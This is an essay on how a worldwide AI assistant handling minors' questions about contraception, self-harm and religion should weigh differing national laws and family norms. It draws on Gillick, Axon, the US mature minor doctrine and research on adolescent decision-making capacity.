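# Whose family norms should a worldwide AI assistant follow when it talks with minors?

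## The question, three cases and the terms needed

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions on almost any subject and in many languages. Many of their users are minors, meaning people below the legal age of majority, which is 18 in most countries. Countries differ on when minors may make decisions alone, what they may keep from their parents and how far parents may supervise them. Families within one country often differ just as much. A clinic or school mostly follows local law and customs on these questions, but the same assistant answers users in Leeds, Amarillo, Mumbai and Durban.

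Somebody therefore has to choose a default, meaning what the assistant does when no law, parent, deployer or user has validly told it otherwise. Never bringing up parents is also a default. The developer (the company that trains the model) chooses first, followed by the deployer (the business or institution that offers the model in a product such as a homework app).

### One message from four places

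Suppose a 15-year-old types: "How can I get contraception without my parents finding out?"

In England, an assistant can accurately reply that the NHS, the public health service, gives under-16s free and confidential advice on contraception. Staff encourage a young patient to consider telling a parent but will not insist, and they normally break confidence only if the patient's safety or welfare is at serious risk.

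That reply would mislead a 15-year-old in Texas. Minors there need a parent's consent for prescribed birth control, as The Texas Tribune (2024) reported after a federal appeals court upheld the requirement. Clinics funded by Title X, the federal family-planning programme, ask for that consent too. Teenagers on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, are an exception, and shops sell emergency contraception over the counter.

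In India, a teenager's visit to a clinic for contraception could lead to a police report. Sex with anyone under 18 is statutory rape under the POCSO Act, the child protection statute of 2012, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *POCSO Act Adolescents Access to Abortion in India* (2024). The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Unveiling the Silent Struggles of Adolescents Seeking Safe Abortion in India* explains that anyone who knows or reasonably believes that such an offence has happened, or is likely to happen, must report it. Both sources discuss abortion, but the duty seems to apply also to a nurse who learns why a 15-year-old wants contraception. If an assistant sends the teenager to a clinic without mentioning this, the teenager's partner could be prosecuted. The law may soften. In January 2026 the Supreme Court asked the government to consider exempting genuine adolescent relationships,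 according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Asks Centre To Consider Introducing Romeo-Juliet Clause*.

South African law comes closest to English practice. Under section 134 of the *Children's Act, 2005*, a provider may give contraceptives without a parent's consent to a child of 12 or older who asks for them. The child must first receive medical advice and an examination. The child has a right to confidentiality, subject to the Act's section on reporting abuse.

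No single reply fits all four places. With the English reply, a teenager in Texas would be told to expect confidentiality that a clinic there may be unable to offer. With the Texas reply, a South African teenager would be told to get permission that South African law does not require. A developer could write a reply vague enough to be true everywhere, such as "rules vary, so talk to an adult you trust", but it would leave out the fact the English teenager most needs, that a free and confidential service exists.

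Adjusting the reply to the country accounts for differences in law but not for differences between families. Alexander Deanda, the Amarillo father who brought the Texas lawsuit, said he was raising three daughters to abstain from sex before marriage and argued that the federal programme violated his rights as a parent. Stephanie LeBleu, who directs the programme for the nonprofit that runs it in Texas, answered that not all teenagers have a trusted adult they can talk to about such things. The two disagree although they live in the same state and under the same statute. In India, Coram's *Overprotected and Underserved* (2025) found that young people believed, contrary to the law, that they had to be 18 to get sexual and reproductive health services. A developer told to "follow local norms" would have to guess whether that means the statute, the common belief about the statute, or the views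 of the particular family.

### Three cases

Contraception is a useful test because courts and legislatures have worked on it for decades. Two further cases raise disputes that are less prominent in debates about contraception.

In the contraception case above, a 15-year-old asks how to get contraception without the parents knowing. The message gives no sign of coercion or of a much older partner, but it doesn't rule out either.

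In the self-harm case, a 14-year-old describes depression and self-harm and asks the assistant not to tell anyone. A parent who knew might prevent a death. But if the parents are causing the distress, telling them might make matters worse, and the assistant may have no way to find out whether they are.

Conversations of this general kind are common. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in autumn 2025 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* surveyed nearly 11,000 children of the same ages in England and Wales and found that one in four had used them for mental health support in the past year. That is double the American share, even though the question covers a shorter period, so wording or sampling probably explains part of the gap. According to Health Tech World's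 *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* (2026), RAND researchers found that the share of adolescents and young adults who ask chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% by November. These figures include conversations about problems as minor as a bad day at school, and disclosures of self-harm are presumably a small fraction of them.

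In the religion case, a 16-year-old doubts the family's religion and wants to read about leaving it. The request involves no medical treatment or evident danger, but many parents feel their authority most strongly over a child's religious upbringing. If the parents find out, the result might range from a tense week to the teenager losing their home, depending on the family. Much medical law covers contraception, but it does not apply here.

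### Five questions that people run together

Arguments about these cases tend to slide between five different questions.

- Consent to treatment: whose agreement does a doctor need? The answer often turns on competence, the ability to understand a particular decision well enough for one's choice to count in law. Gillick competence, the English test for under-16s, is one version.
- Confidentiality: must the person who hears something in confidence keep it from the minor's parents?
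- Access to information: may the minor read or hear about the subject at all?
- Consent to data processing: whose agreement does a company need before it stores and uses what the minor types?
- Supervision of an account: may a parent change the settings, receive alerts or read the conversations, for instance through a linked account, which connects the minor's account to the parent's?

The case of the 15-year-old in South Africa shows how far the answers can diverge. This teenager can get contraceptives without a parent's consent, and the provider must normally keep the matter confidential. Section 13 of the *Children's Act, 2005* also gives every child a right to information on sexuality and reproduction, separate from the right to confidentiality. However, the Information Regulator's *Guidance Note on Processing of Personal Information of Children* (2021) starts from a prohibition on processing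 children's personal information and then lists exceptions. The obvious exception for a commercial chatbot is the prior consent of a "competent person", usually a parent. The teenager may therefore need a parent's consent to open an account and ask about contraceptives, even though they can get them without it.

None of these provisions settles whether the parent may then read the chat. The closest is a condition that the Regulator can impose when it specially authorises a company to process children's data, which requires the company to give the competent person, on request, a reasonable means to review the processing. It is not obvious whether "the processing" includes the words of the conversation.

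Minors who can consent to care alone may not have a right to confidentiality, and those who cannot may still have one. Under the Texas Legislature's *Family Code*, a child may consent alone to counselling for suicide prevention, but the counsellor may inform the parents even without the child's agreement. In NHS practice on contraception, a teenager cannot consent alone if staff think they are not mature enough to decide, but the consultation stays confidential.

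Data rules can also decide matters their drafters did not have in mind. India's new rules require platforms to get verifiable parental consent before they process the personal information of anyone under 18, as Biometric Update reported. The underlying law applies from 13 May 2027, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. From then on, an Indian 16-year-old in the religion case may need a parent's approval to have an account, although the rule has nothing to do with religion. In the United Kingdom, a child can consent to this processing from the age of 13. *Using children's information*, from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, adds an exception that lets providers of preventive and counselling services accept a younger child's consent.

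### Degrees of parental involvement

How far an assistant brings parents in is a matter of degree. Six steps cover the main possibilities:

1. No mention of parents. The assistant answers the question and leaves the family out of it.
2. Suggesting a trusted adult. The assistant recommends talking to someone, who might be an aunt, a teacher or a nurse.
3. Urging the minor to tell a parent. The assistant argues for it, and may help to find the words, but it answers the original question either way.
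4. Refusing to help without a parent. The assistant holds back the answer until a parent agrees or takes part.
5. Alerting a parent in danger. The assistant, or the company that runs it, contacts a parent when the conversation suggests a serious risk.
6. Giving a parent the full conversation. The parent can read everything, whether or not there is any danger.

NHS staff work at step 3 on contraception, because they encourage minors to tell a parent but help them either way. The Texas rule requiring parental consent for prescribed birth control corresponds to step 4.

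The scale is only a rough ordering. A refusal at step 4 doesn't inform the parents. They can veto the help only if the teenager goes to them, so a minor who would rather give up than ask gets neither the help nor a parent's involvement. An alert at step 5 can be combined with any gentler step. For example, a default might suggest a trusted adult in ordinary conversations and alert a parent in an emergency.

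Some professional practices fall between the steps. In the self-harm case, NHS staff would usually tell nobody. If they fear serious injury or hear of strong suicidal feelings, they may have to tell someone, and they should let the young person know first. According to West Yorkshire Healthier Together, a regional NHS site for families, that someone may be a mental health worker, a psychiatrist or a social worker rather than a parent. A Texas counsellor may tell parents what treatment a child has received or needs, which reveals more than a warning of danger but much less than a transcript.

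### How an assistant's position differs from a professional's

The GMC's *0–18 years*, guidance from the body that regulates British doctors, covers when a doctor may give a 15-year-old contraception without the parents' knowledge. The doctor must judge, among other things, whether the patient understands the advice and whether treatment without the parents' knowledge is in the patient's best interests. An AI assistant can explain contraception clearly, check whether the user has understood, and encourage a talk with a parent, but it usually does not know enough to judge the user's best interests.

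The assistant rarely knows the user's age for certain. A 15-year-old may have entered 18 at sign-up. Some developers use age prediction, which estimates from behaviour on the service whether a user is under 18, but it can misclassify both minors and adults. The ICO tells organisations that are unsure whether they are dealing with children to be cautious. In the contraception case, though, it is unclear which response is cautious. The regulator's advice to limit the use of personal information favours telling nobody, while many parents would call it cautious to involve them.

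The user's location is also uncertain. An internet connection may indicate a country, but it will mislead when a family is on holiday or the user runs software that hides the location. Within the United States, the rules can differ between states. Laws also change faster than developers retrain models, so a model that learned the rules of 2026 will get some of them wrong. India's data rule takes effect in 2027, and the British government plans to bar under-16s from certain social media from spring of the same year, according to DCMS's *New rules to protect children online* (2026).

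A teacher may also know the family, having met the parents, taught an older sister and noticed a change since the autumn. An assistant has only one written account of the household, from the person who wants the secret kept, though that person may be entirely right about the parents.

Professionals sometimes have little more to go on. The Texas code allows a counsellor to rely on the child's own written statement of the grounds for consenting alone, but if the statement is false, the counsellor is liable only for negligence or wilful misconduct. The provision covers licensed or certified physicians, psychologists, counsellors and social workers, but not software. India's reporting duty raises the reverse problem, because it binds anyone who knows of an offence. It is unclear whether a company whose system received a teenager's message "knows" what the message contained.

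Unlike a clinic, an assistant also has a verbatim record of the conversation. A doctor who decides to inform a parent gives a summary and chooses what to leave out. The company that runs an assistant can give a parent the full conversation by changing a setting, which is hardly possible after an ordinary consultation.

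## When the law treats a minor as able to decide

When a 15-year-old asks for contraception in secret, British doctors follow advice that goes back to a lawsuit Victoria Gillick, a mother of five girls, began in 1982. She lost it in 1985 in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Courts in several other countries have since drawn on the decision.

### The Gillick case

In December 1980 the Department of Health and Social Security revised its guidance on family planning for young people. It asked doctors always to try to persuade an under-16 to involve a parent, and to assume that giving contraceptive advice without a parent's consent would be most unusual. But the department feared that some teenagers would stay away if consultations were no longer confidential, so in exceptional cases it left the decision to the doctor's clinical judgement. The House of Lords' *Gillick v West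 Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985) reproduces the guidance in full.

Mrs Gillick wrote to her area health authority in March 1981 and forbade its staff to give her daughters contraceptive or abortion advice or treatment without her consent while they were under 16. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for the doctor. She then asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. Nobody suggested that any of the daughters was about to visit a clinic. To win, Mrs Gillick had to show that a parent has an absolute veto except in cases of emergency, abandonment or a court order. A High Court judge dismissed the claim, and three Court of Appeal judges allowed it. The House of Lords reversed that decision by three votes to two, so she lost even though five of the nine judges who heard the case took her side.

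Her lawyers argued that a girl under 16 cannot legally consent, that secret treatment infringes the parents' rights, and that a doctor who prescribes contraception to the girl helps a man commit the crime of sex with someone under 16.

Lord Fraser thought it close to absurd that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set. Mrs Gillick's side relied on section 8 of the Family Law Reform Act 1969, which makes a 16- or 17-year-old's consent to treatment as effective as an adult's. They argued that Parliament would not have needed to say this if younger children could already consent. But the same section preserves any consent that was already effective before 1969, so it leaves the position of under-16s open. Lord Fraser held that parents' rights exist for the child's benefit, and only so far as they help parents carry out their duties. He adopted an earlier judge's description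 of a "dwindling right" that begins as control and ends as little more than advice. Whether a doctor committed a crime would depend on the doctor's intention, and a doctor who honestly acted in the girl's interests was unlikely to commit one.

### Lord Scarman's test and Lord Fraser's conditions

Lord Scarman agreed with Lord Fraser but gave his own account of the law, which is the source of Gillick competence. He held that a parent's right to decide on treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed". Whether a particular child meets that test is a question of fact. He set a high standard for contraception. The girl must not only understand the advice but also be able to weigh moral and family questions, especially her relationship with her parents, the emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion, and the health risks of sex at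 her age.

Lord Fraser gave a list instead. A doctor may go ahead without the parents' consent, or even their knowledge, if satisfied that:

1. the girl will understand the advice;
2. the doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents, or to let the doctor tell them;
3. she is very likely to begin or continue having sex with or without contraception;
4. her physical or mental health, or both, will probably suffer without advice or treatment;
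5. her best interests require the doctor to act without parental consent.

These are the Fraser guidelines. They differ from Gillick competence, though people often use the two names interchangeably. Gillick competence is about what one person can understand, and it can apply to any treatment. Only the first of Lord Fraser's conditions is about understanding. The rest concern the girl's behaviour, health, parents and interests. A thoughtful 15-year-old who understands contraception and has no plans to have sex this year is probably Gillick competent, but she fails the third condition. A 14-year-old who knows how the pill works and will keep having sex with or without it may meet all five conditions without having thought much about the family questions Lord Scarman had in mind.

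The judges gave the difference little weight. Lord Scarman also wanted the doctor to try persuasion first, and to prescribe in secret only if the girl's circumstances called for it. Lord Bridge, the third judge in the majority, agreed with both of them. But if a parent's right ends once the child is competent, as Lord Scarman held, it is hard to see how a parent could later overrule the child. Lord Fraser's version depends throughout on the child's welfare, so it leaves more room for a parent to do so.

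Both judges also spoke sometimes of a child who understands and sometimes of one who is capable of understanding. Cave (2014), in *Goodbye Gillick?*, shows that the difference affects what a doctor must do. If the child must actually understand, the doctor has to explain first and check afterwards. If capability is enough, the doctor can assess the patient before explaining anything and then decide how much to explain.

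The two dissenting judges reasoned very differently. Lord Brandon went further than Mrs Gillick had asked. He thought the criminal law and the fear of pregnancy deterred young couples from having sex, and that contraception largely removed that fear. He concluded that supplying it to a girl under 16 was unlawful even if her parents agreed, and that a girl who said she would have sex anyway should be told to wait until she was 16.

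Lord Templeman accepted that an intelligent 15-year-old could consent to the removal of tonsils or an appendix, whatever the parents thought, but he did not accept that any girl under 16 was mature enough to decide about sex and contraception. He also objected that a doctor at a family planning clinic knows only what the girl chooses to say, and so cannot reliably judge her best interests without hearing from a parent. The majority's answer was, in effect, to trust doctors' judgment. Lord Templeman added that neither side had produced evidence on whether confidential contraception would increase or reduce pregnancies or sexual activity.

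### When a competent minor says no

Mrs Gillick's case was about minors who wanted treatment. Within a few years the courts heard cases about minors who refused it, and the judges were much less willing to let them decide.

The Court of Appeal's *Re R (A Minor)* (1992) concerned a 15-year-old girl who refused medication and could make a rational and informed decision only at some times. Lord Donaldson said the court could override her refusal even if she were competent. The court's next case, *Re W*, concerned a 16-year-old with anorexia. According to The Independent's *Court can order medical treatment for minor* (1992), which calls the girl J, her parents had died and she was in local authority care. She wanted to stay in the unit where she lived, but the authority wanted to move her to a specialist hospital. The first judge found her able to make an informed decision but still authorised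 the treatment. During her appeal, she deteriorated until there was a serious risk of irreversible harm to her brain and reproductive organs, and the appeal judges authorised the move.

Lord Donaldson reasoned that consent gives a doctor a defence to a charge of assault or a claim for trespass to the person. The doctor needs only one valid consent, which can come from a competent minor, a parent or the court. He therefore held that a minor's refusal could not cancel consent from a parent or the court. He also held that parents could not override a 16-year-old's consent under section 8, though the court could.

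The judges meant the power to be used sparingly. In *Re W (a minor)*, Lord Justice Balcombe wrote of a "strong predilection to give effect to the child's wishes", which would give way if a refusal would probably lead to death or severe permanent injury. Lord Donaldson conceded that a doctor could in theory perform an abortion on an unwilling 16-year-old with her parents' consent, but he thought medical ethics made this very unlikely unless the abortion was truly in her interests.

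A court's power to override a competent minor's refusal of treatment is more secure than a parent's. Sir James Munby reconsidered the court's power in 2021 in the case of X, a Jehovah's Witness of nearly 16 who had sickle cell syndrome and refused blood. As Cave's *Confirmation of the High Court's Power to Override a Child's Treatment Decision* (2021) recounts, he accepted that she was competent, described her as mature and wise beyond her years, and held that a court could still order a transfusion. But he turned down the hospital's request for standing permission to transfuse her until she was 18, partly because he did not want to give clinicians a general power to overrule her. He left open whether a parent may override a competent refusal. Two years earlier, in the Supreme Court, Lady Hale had called the proposition that a parent may do so controversial.

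Later that year the Court of Appeal heard the cases of two more young Jehovah's Witnesses. 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021) reports that both were competent, but that judges had still declared it lawful to give them blood if an operation went badly wrong, though neither needed it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The older child and medical treatment decisions* (2024) discusses another case, in which a judge had to decide whether to authorise blood products for a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness facing a planned operation.

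All these patients risked death or grave injury. In less extreme cases, a competent child's choice can be decisive. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is a refusal by a 16 or 17 year old of treatment determinative?* cites a 2014 case in which a judge held that a competent 13-year-old girl could decide for herself whether to have an abortion.

### Should consent and refusal count equally?

Many academic lawyers think the law is incoherent on this point. Wheeler (2022) regards the law as settled. But in *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood*, a note for hospital staff, he calls it a paradox that young people have the capacity to decide and yet no right to refuse life-saving treatment.

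One argument for treating a minor's consent and refusal alike is that both require the same ability, as Lord Justice Balcombe himself accepted in logic. Cave gives the example of a minor choosing between radiotherapy and palliative care. The clinician checks whether the minor can compare the two, and a minor who can do so understands what it means to turn either down. Another argument is that if a doctor can say "agree, or we will ask the court", a minor who then agrees has not fully consented. The cut-off at 18 may also achieve little. In a case from the early 1990s, a judge ordered a transfusion for a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness, who refused further treatment on reaching 18 and died.

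One reply is that consenting and refusing carry different risks, even if they require the same understanding. A doctor who asks for consent has already concluded that the treatment would help, so the doctor's judgement is a safeguard for a minor who agrees by mistake but not for one who refuses by mistake. The other reply is that a court that overrides a 15-year-old's refusal protects the choices they will make as an adult. Lord Justice Nolan thought the court had a duty to ensure, so far as it could, that children survive to 18, after which they may do as they wish with their lives.

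Sir James Munby treated refusal and consent alike, holding that the court may override any decision by a child about treatment that puts the child's life or health at risk. In a 2021 commentary, Cave doubts that this is right for consent at 16 and 17, given the wording of section 8. She argues that it would be better to refine the test of competence so that it identifies the minors whose decisions deserve respect.

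The replies are persuasive for the blood transfusion cases but much weaker when refusal is less dangerous, because a 16-year-old who turns down acne tablets or counselling for mild anxiety can change their mind next month. They also have little bearing on the contraception case, where the 15-year-old is asking for treatment and going without it may be riskier.

### Who judges competence

*Bell v Tavistock* concerned whether judges could set general standards of competence for a disputed treatment. The Tavistock clinic in London assessed young people with gender dysphoria and referred some to hospitals that could prescribe puberty blockers. One claimant, Quincy Bell, had taken the drugs at 16 and later regretted the treatment. The other was the mother of a child on the waiting list. They argued that no one under 18 could validly consent, so a court should approve every prescription. The case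 did not involve secrecy from parents, because the clinic and the hospitals required the parents' consent as well as the child's.

The High Court rejected the claim in December 2020 but declared what a child under 16 would have to understand to consent. The Court of Appeal's *Bell v Tavistock* (2021) quotes the eight points, which included the effects on fertility and sexual function and the "fact" that the vast majority of patients go on to cross-sex hormones. The High Court judges thought it highly unlikely that a child of 13 or under could ever be competent to consent, and were very doubtful about 14- and 15-year-olds. They suggested that clinicians might want a court's approval even for 16- and 17-year-olds.

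The appeal judges set the declaration aside in September 2021 and held that the guidance should not have been given. Experts disputed several of the eight points, and a declaration would have turned those points into law. The cost and delay of going to court would have denied many patients treatment. Above all, the court "was not in a position to generalise" about what people of different ages can understand. The appeal judges read *Gillick* as leaving doctors to decide whether a patient under 16 is competent, for puberty blockers as well as for contraception, which was just as controversial in 1985. They took no position on whether the treatment was wise. The government has since barred new prescriptions of puberty blockers to under-18s for gender dysphoria outside research. This removes the option for most patients but does not change the test of competence.

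The *Bell* appeal shows how hard it is to justify an age rule like the High Court's as a statement about children's abilities. An AI developer may still adopt such a rule, for example that nobody under 14 can follow a discussion of contraception, because it cannot assess users one by one. It should then admit that it chose the rule for convenience.

### Fixed ages and other designs

The obvious alternative to individual assessment is a fixed age limit, such as the 16 in section 8 of the 1969 Act. A receptionist can apply it, and patients know whether they meet it before making an appointment. Lord Scarman objected that the law would be imposing fixed limits on the continuous process of growing up. He thought that if certainty justified such limits, Parliament should set them after weighing all the factors, because a court hears only the evidence that the parties bring. Legislatures set very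 different limits, such as 12 for contraceptives in South Africa and 16 in England's 1969 Act.

English law assesses children under 16 individually, presumes that 16- and 17-year-olds are competent to consent, and gives people the right to refuse life-saving treatment only at 18. The presumption does not always hold. Cave explains that a 16-year-old who cannot decide because of immaturity, rather than an impairment of the mind, probably has capacity under the adult statute but lacks competence to consent.

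Scotland's version is in the Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991, which gives people general legal capacity at 16. A younger patient can consent to treatment if the attending doctor thinks they are capable of understanding its nature and possible consequences. The Act specifies who judges, resolves Cave's puzzle in favour of capability, and omits Lord Scarman's moral and family questions. Cave notes that whether Scots can refuse life-saving treatment from 16 is arguable until someone brings a test case.

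Australia's High Court adopted the *Gillick* approach in 1992 in *Marion's case*, which concerned a 14-year-old whose severe intellectual disability meant she could not meet the test. Her parents wanted her sterilised. The court held that parents' power shrinks as a child's understanding grows, but that even when a child will never be competent, parents cannot authorise a non-therapeutic sterilisation without a judge's approval.

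The result of an individual assessment also depends on who makes it. Cave cites a survey in Queensland, where the law relies on *Gillick*, that found general practitioners varied widely in how they would handle a minor's contentious request. The law reform commission in New South Wales thought the uncertainty serious enough to draft a statute in 2008. Under its proposal, a competent young person could accept or refuse care without a parent's agreement. English courts have declined to treat acceptance and refusal alike in this way.

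The Supreme Court of Canada took a middle course in *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009). A.C., a 14-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Crohn's disease, was bleeding internally and refused a transfusion on religious grounds. Psychiatrists who examined her reported that she understood what she was refusing, but a judge ordered the transfusion under a Manitoba statute that let courts decide for under-16s according to their best interests. She argued that the statute violated her constitutional rights. Justice Abella, in the leading opinion, upheld it by reading maturity into "best interests". Courts must give more weight to a young person's views the more mature that person is, and must examine their maturity more closely when the consequences are graver. Justice Abella foresaw cases in which "the child's wishes will become the controlling factor" (quoted in Cave). Justice Binnie dissented, arguing that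 the state has no reason left to take the decision away from a young person who really is mature.

This sliding scale fits ordinary moral intuition better than a single threshold. Its weakness is that a judge who dislikes the outcome can always require more maturity. Cave makes a similar complaint about some English cases, in which judges avoided having to overrule a competent child by raising the standard of competence so high that hardly any child could meet it.

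### The mature minor doctrine in the United States

In most of the United States, a parent must consent to a minor's medical care, except for certain services exempted by statute. Courts in a few states have also adopted the mature minor doctrine, which lets a sufficiently mature minor make some medical decisions.

In *Cardwell v. Bechtold* (1987), Tennessee's leading case, a girl of 17 years and seven months went to an osteopath for a bad back without telling her parents. He treated her, she turned out to have a herniated disc, and the family sued him. They claimed, among other things, that he had committed battery by touching her without valid consent. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that she had been mature enough to consent. It adopted the old common-law "rule of sevens", under which a child below 7 has no capacity, a child from 7 to 14 is presumed to lack it, and a minor over 14 is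 presumed to have it. Evidence about the individual can rebut either presumption. The court told judges to consider the minor's age, ability, experience, education and maturity, and the nature and risks of the treatment.

*In re E.G.* (1989) concerned a 17-year-old with leukaemia, a Jehovah's Witness who refused transfusions with her mother's support. The Illinois Supreme Court went further than English law, holding that a minor who proves maturity by clear and convincing evidence may accept or refuse treatment, even when life is at stake. But the court also required judges to weigh the refusal against the state's interests, including preserving life and protecting parents' interests. If E.G.'s mother had opposed the refusal, her opposition would have weighed heavily against it.

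Clinicians seem to rely on the doctrine rarely. Coleman and Rosoff (2013), in *The Legal Authority of Mature Minors to Consent to General Medical Treatment*, warned paediatricians that most states had no general rule of this kind. Where one exists, a doctor usually learns whether a patient was mature enough only after being sued, as happened to the osteopath in Tennessee. Phoning a parent is safer, and the parent's insurance usually pays for the visit. For contraception or sexually transmitted infections, a specific statute often gives a clearer answer, and for abortion some states have let a judge assess the minor's maturity instead. Tennessee's legislature has also narrowed the doctrine since *Cardwell*. An assistant should therefore not tell an American teenager that being mature is enough to get treatment without a parent's consent.

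### What research says about adolescents' capacity

All these rules assume something about what minors can do. The classic experiment remains Weithorn and Campbell's *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982). They gave 96 healthy people, 24 each at ages 9, 14, 18 and 21, four imaginary dilemmas about diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bed-wetting. They scored whether each person made a choice, whether it was reasonable, the reasons for it, and how well the person understood the facts. The 14-year-olds generally did as well as the adults, except in the epilepsy dilemma, where they more often turned down medication, apparently because its side effects would change how they looked. The 9-year-olds understood and reasoned less well, although their choices were mostly sensible.

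The study can't prove that 14-year-olds decide like adults, though it is often cited as proof. Two groups of 24 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed smaller ones. Nobody in the study was ill or frightened, and the epilepsy result suggests that worries typical of the age can affect a choice even when it is hypothetical.

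In *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research for Measuring Children's Competence to Consent to Clinical Research*, Hein and colleagues (2014) interviewed 161 Dutch patients aged 6 to 18 whose doctors had invited them to join medical studies. They compared the interview scores with experts' judgements of competence. Children younger than 9.6 years were generally not competent, those older than 11.2 generally were, and the best single cutoff was 10.4. These ages are low, but a child deciding whether to join a study with a parent and a doctor at hand is much better protected than one seeking contraception in secret, and the experts' judgement is itself an imperfect standard.

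The broadest evidence comes from *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle et al., 2019), a study of 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries, including China, Colombia, India, Jordan, Kenya and Sweden. Cognitive capacity, the basis of logical thinking, reached adult levels at around 16. Psychosocial maturity, the ability to show restraint in emotional, exciting or risky situations, was still developing after 18. The researchers concluded that the law could reasonably set a lower age for decisions made calmly and a higher one for decisions made under pressure.

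Their results extended an earlier American study of 935 people by Steinberg and colleagues (2009), which found much the same gap. Fischer and colleagues replied at the time that a few narrow tests misrepresent development, because the same teenager can perform very differently with and without support. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2023) later pooled four data sets with 10,766 people aged 8 to 35, and found that executive function, which includes planning and self-control, settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. This is somewhat later than 16, so the exact age seems to depend on what researchers measure. Both the American and the eleven-country study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up.

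The Dutch figure of about 11 and the international figure of about 16 conflict less than they seem to, because Hein and colleagues asked whether a child understood enough for one decision, while Icenogle and colleagues asked when adolescents perform as well as adults. The test in English law is also whether a child understands enough, though Lord Scarman set a demanding standard for it. On balance, the research supports treating many 14- and 15-year-olds as able to understand a well-explained medical choice when they are calm. It gives much less reason to trust a decision made during a family argument.

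### Could a text chat support a finding of Gillick competence?

A clinician who assesses a 15-year-old for contraception first checks her understanding by explaining the options, asking her to put them into her own words, and following up any answer that sounds rehearsed. An assistant can do the same, but it cannot tell whether the user copied the answers from somewhere else. Lord Scarman's moral and family questions also work reasonably well in writing. An assistant can ask what would happen at home if a parent found out, or what the user would do if the contraception failed, and some teenagers will write more openly than they would speak.

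Pressure is much harder to detect. A clinician can see the patient alone and may notice an older boyfriend in the waiting room who answers for her, but in a chat the boyfriend could be the one typing. Stability over time is also hard to judge. The girl in *Re R* could decide rationally on some days but not others, and a single conversation shows only one of those days. An assistant that stores past chats might judge stability better than a doctor meeting the patient for the first time.

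Applying Lord Fraser's remaining conditions requires facts as well as conversation. An assistant can ask a girl whether she will have sex regardless, but whether she meets the conditions about her health and best interests may depend on her medical history and her partner's age. Lord Templeman's complaint about clinic doctors applies more strongly to software that cannot examine her or call a colleague.

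Lord Scarman was willing to leave these judgements to doctors because they belonged to a trained profession with a strict code and would face severe penalties if they abused the power. A chatbot belongs to no profession, and no regulator can strike it off. A chat transcript in which a minor sounds competent might help a nurse prepare for an appointment, but it could not replace the nurse's own judgement of whether the minor is competent.

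An assistant can answer much of what minors ask without a finding that the minor is competent to decide. Doctors need consent because treatment without it can be an assault, but explaining how the pill works involves no physical contact. Lord Templeman, though he dissented in *Gillick*, knew of no authority that stopped a minor from seeking advice or a doctor from giving it. But Lord Brandon thought contraceptive advice to under-16s unlawful, and Lord Fraser's conditions cover advice as well as treatment, so the judges did not treat information as entirely free of limits. In the contraception case, the assistant can still explain the options, say where to go, and leave the clinic to assess competence. The religion case involves no treatment, but Lord Scarman's broader principle, that parental right yields once a child can make up their own mind on the matter in question, would still favour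 a 16-year-old who wants to read.

In the self-harm case, the assistant cannot as easily leave the judgement to a clinic, because the 14-year-old may never go to one. Lord Donaldson said in *Re W* that anorexia can destroy the ability to make an informed choice, and severe depression may do something similar. A clear message is therefore weak evidence that the writer is competent to refuse help. An assistant that keeps the secret would need a better reason than the user's apparent maturity.

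## What a minor may keep from parents

The 14-year-old in the self-harm case asks for secrecy, not treatment. *Gillick* decides whose consent a doctor needs, but other rules govern what the doctor may tell the parents. In England, confidentiality doesn't depend on the patient's ability to consent. In *Re C* (1990), the Court of Appeal indicated that the people who had looked after a baby owed her a duty of confidence. Under the Texas rule on suicide counselling, by contrast, a teenager can consent but has no right to secrecy.

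### Sue Axon's challenge

In 2004 the Department of Health told doctors and nurses that they owed patients under 16 the same confidentiality as anyone else. Sue Axon, a divorced mother whose two youngest daughters were then 12 and 15, asked the High Court to declare the guidance unlawful. She still regretted having had an abortion twenty years earlier. She wanted to be there to advise and look after her daughters if one of them ever considered an abortion.

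Her claim was narrower than Mrs Gillick's because she did not ask for a veto. She wanted doctors to inform parents before giving advice or treatment on contraception, sexually transmitted infections or abortion, unless telling them might harm the child's health. Failing that, she wanted the same rule for abortion alone.

Mr Justice Silber rejected both versions in *R (Axon) v Secretary of State for Health*, the High Court's *[2006] EWHC 37 (Admin)* (2006). He saw some force in Axon's argument that parents cannot guide a child through something they know nothing about. But he reasoned that if doctors had to inform parents, Mrs Gillick should have won. He also saw a practical flaw in the exception for children whom disclosure might harm. A girl could not know at the start of a consultation whether the doctor would apply the exception to her, and that uncertainty might keep her away. An assistant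 that alerts parents only to "serious" problems has the same difficulty if the user cannot tell what counts as serious.

The judge relied heavily on what happened after the Court of Appeal ruled in Mrs Gillick's favour in December 1984. The number of girls under 16 seeking contraceptive advice fell from 1.7 to 1.2 per thousand before the House of Lords reversed the ruling ten months later, and attendance did not recover until at least 1988–89. He called these figures clear and powerful evidence of what happens without confidentiality. They are less clear than he suggested because the 1984 ruling also required parental consent. Some girls may have stayed away because they expected a refusal, whether or not anyone told their parents. The judge also accepted that no statistics unequivocally showed that ending confidentiality would lead to more infections.

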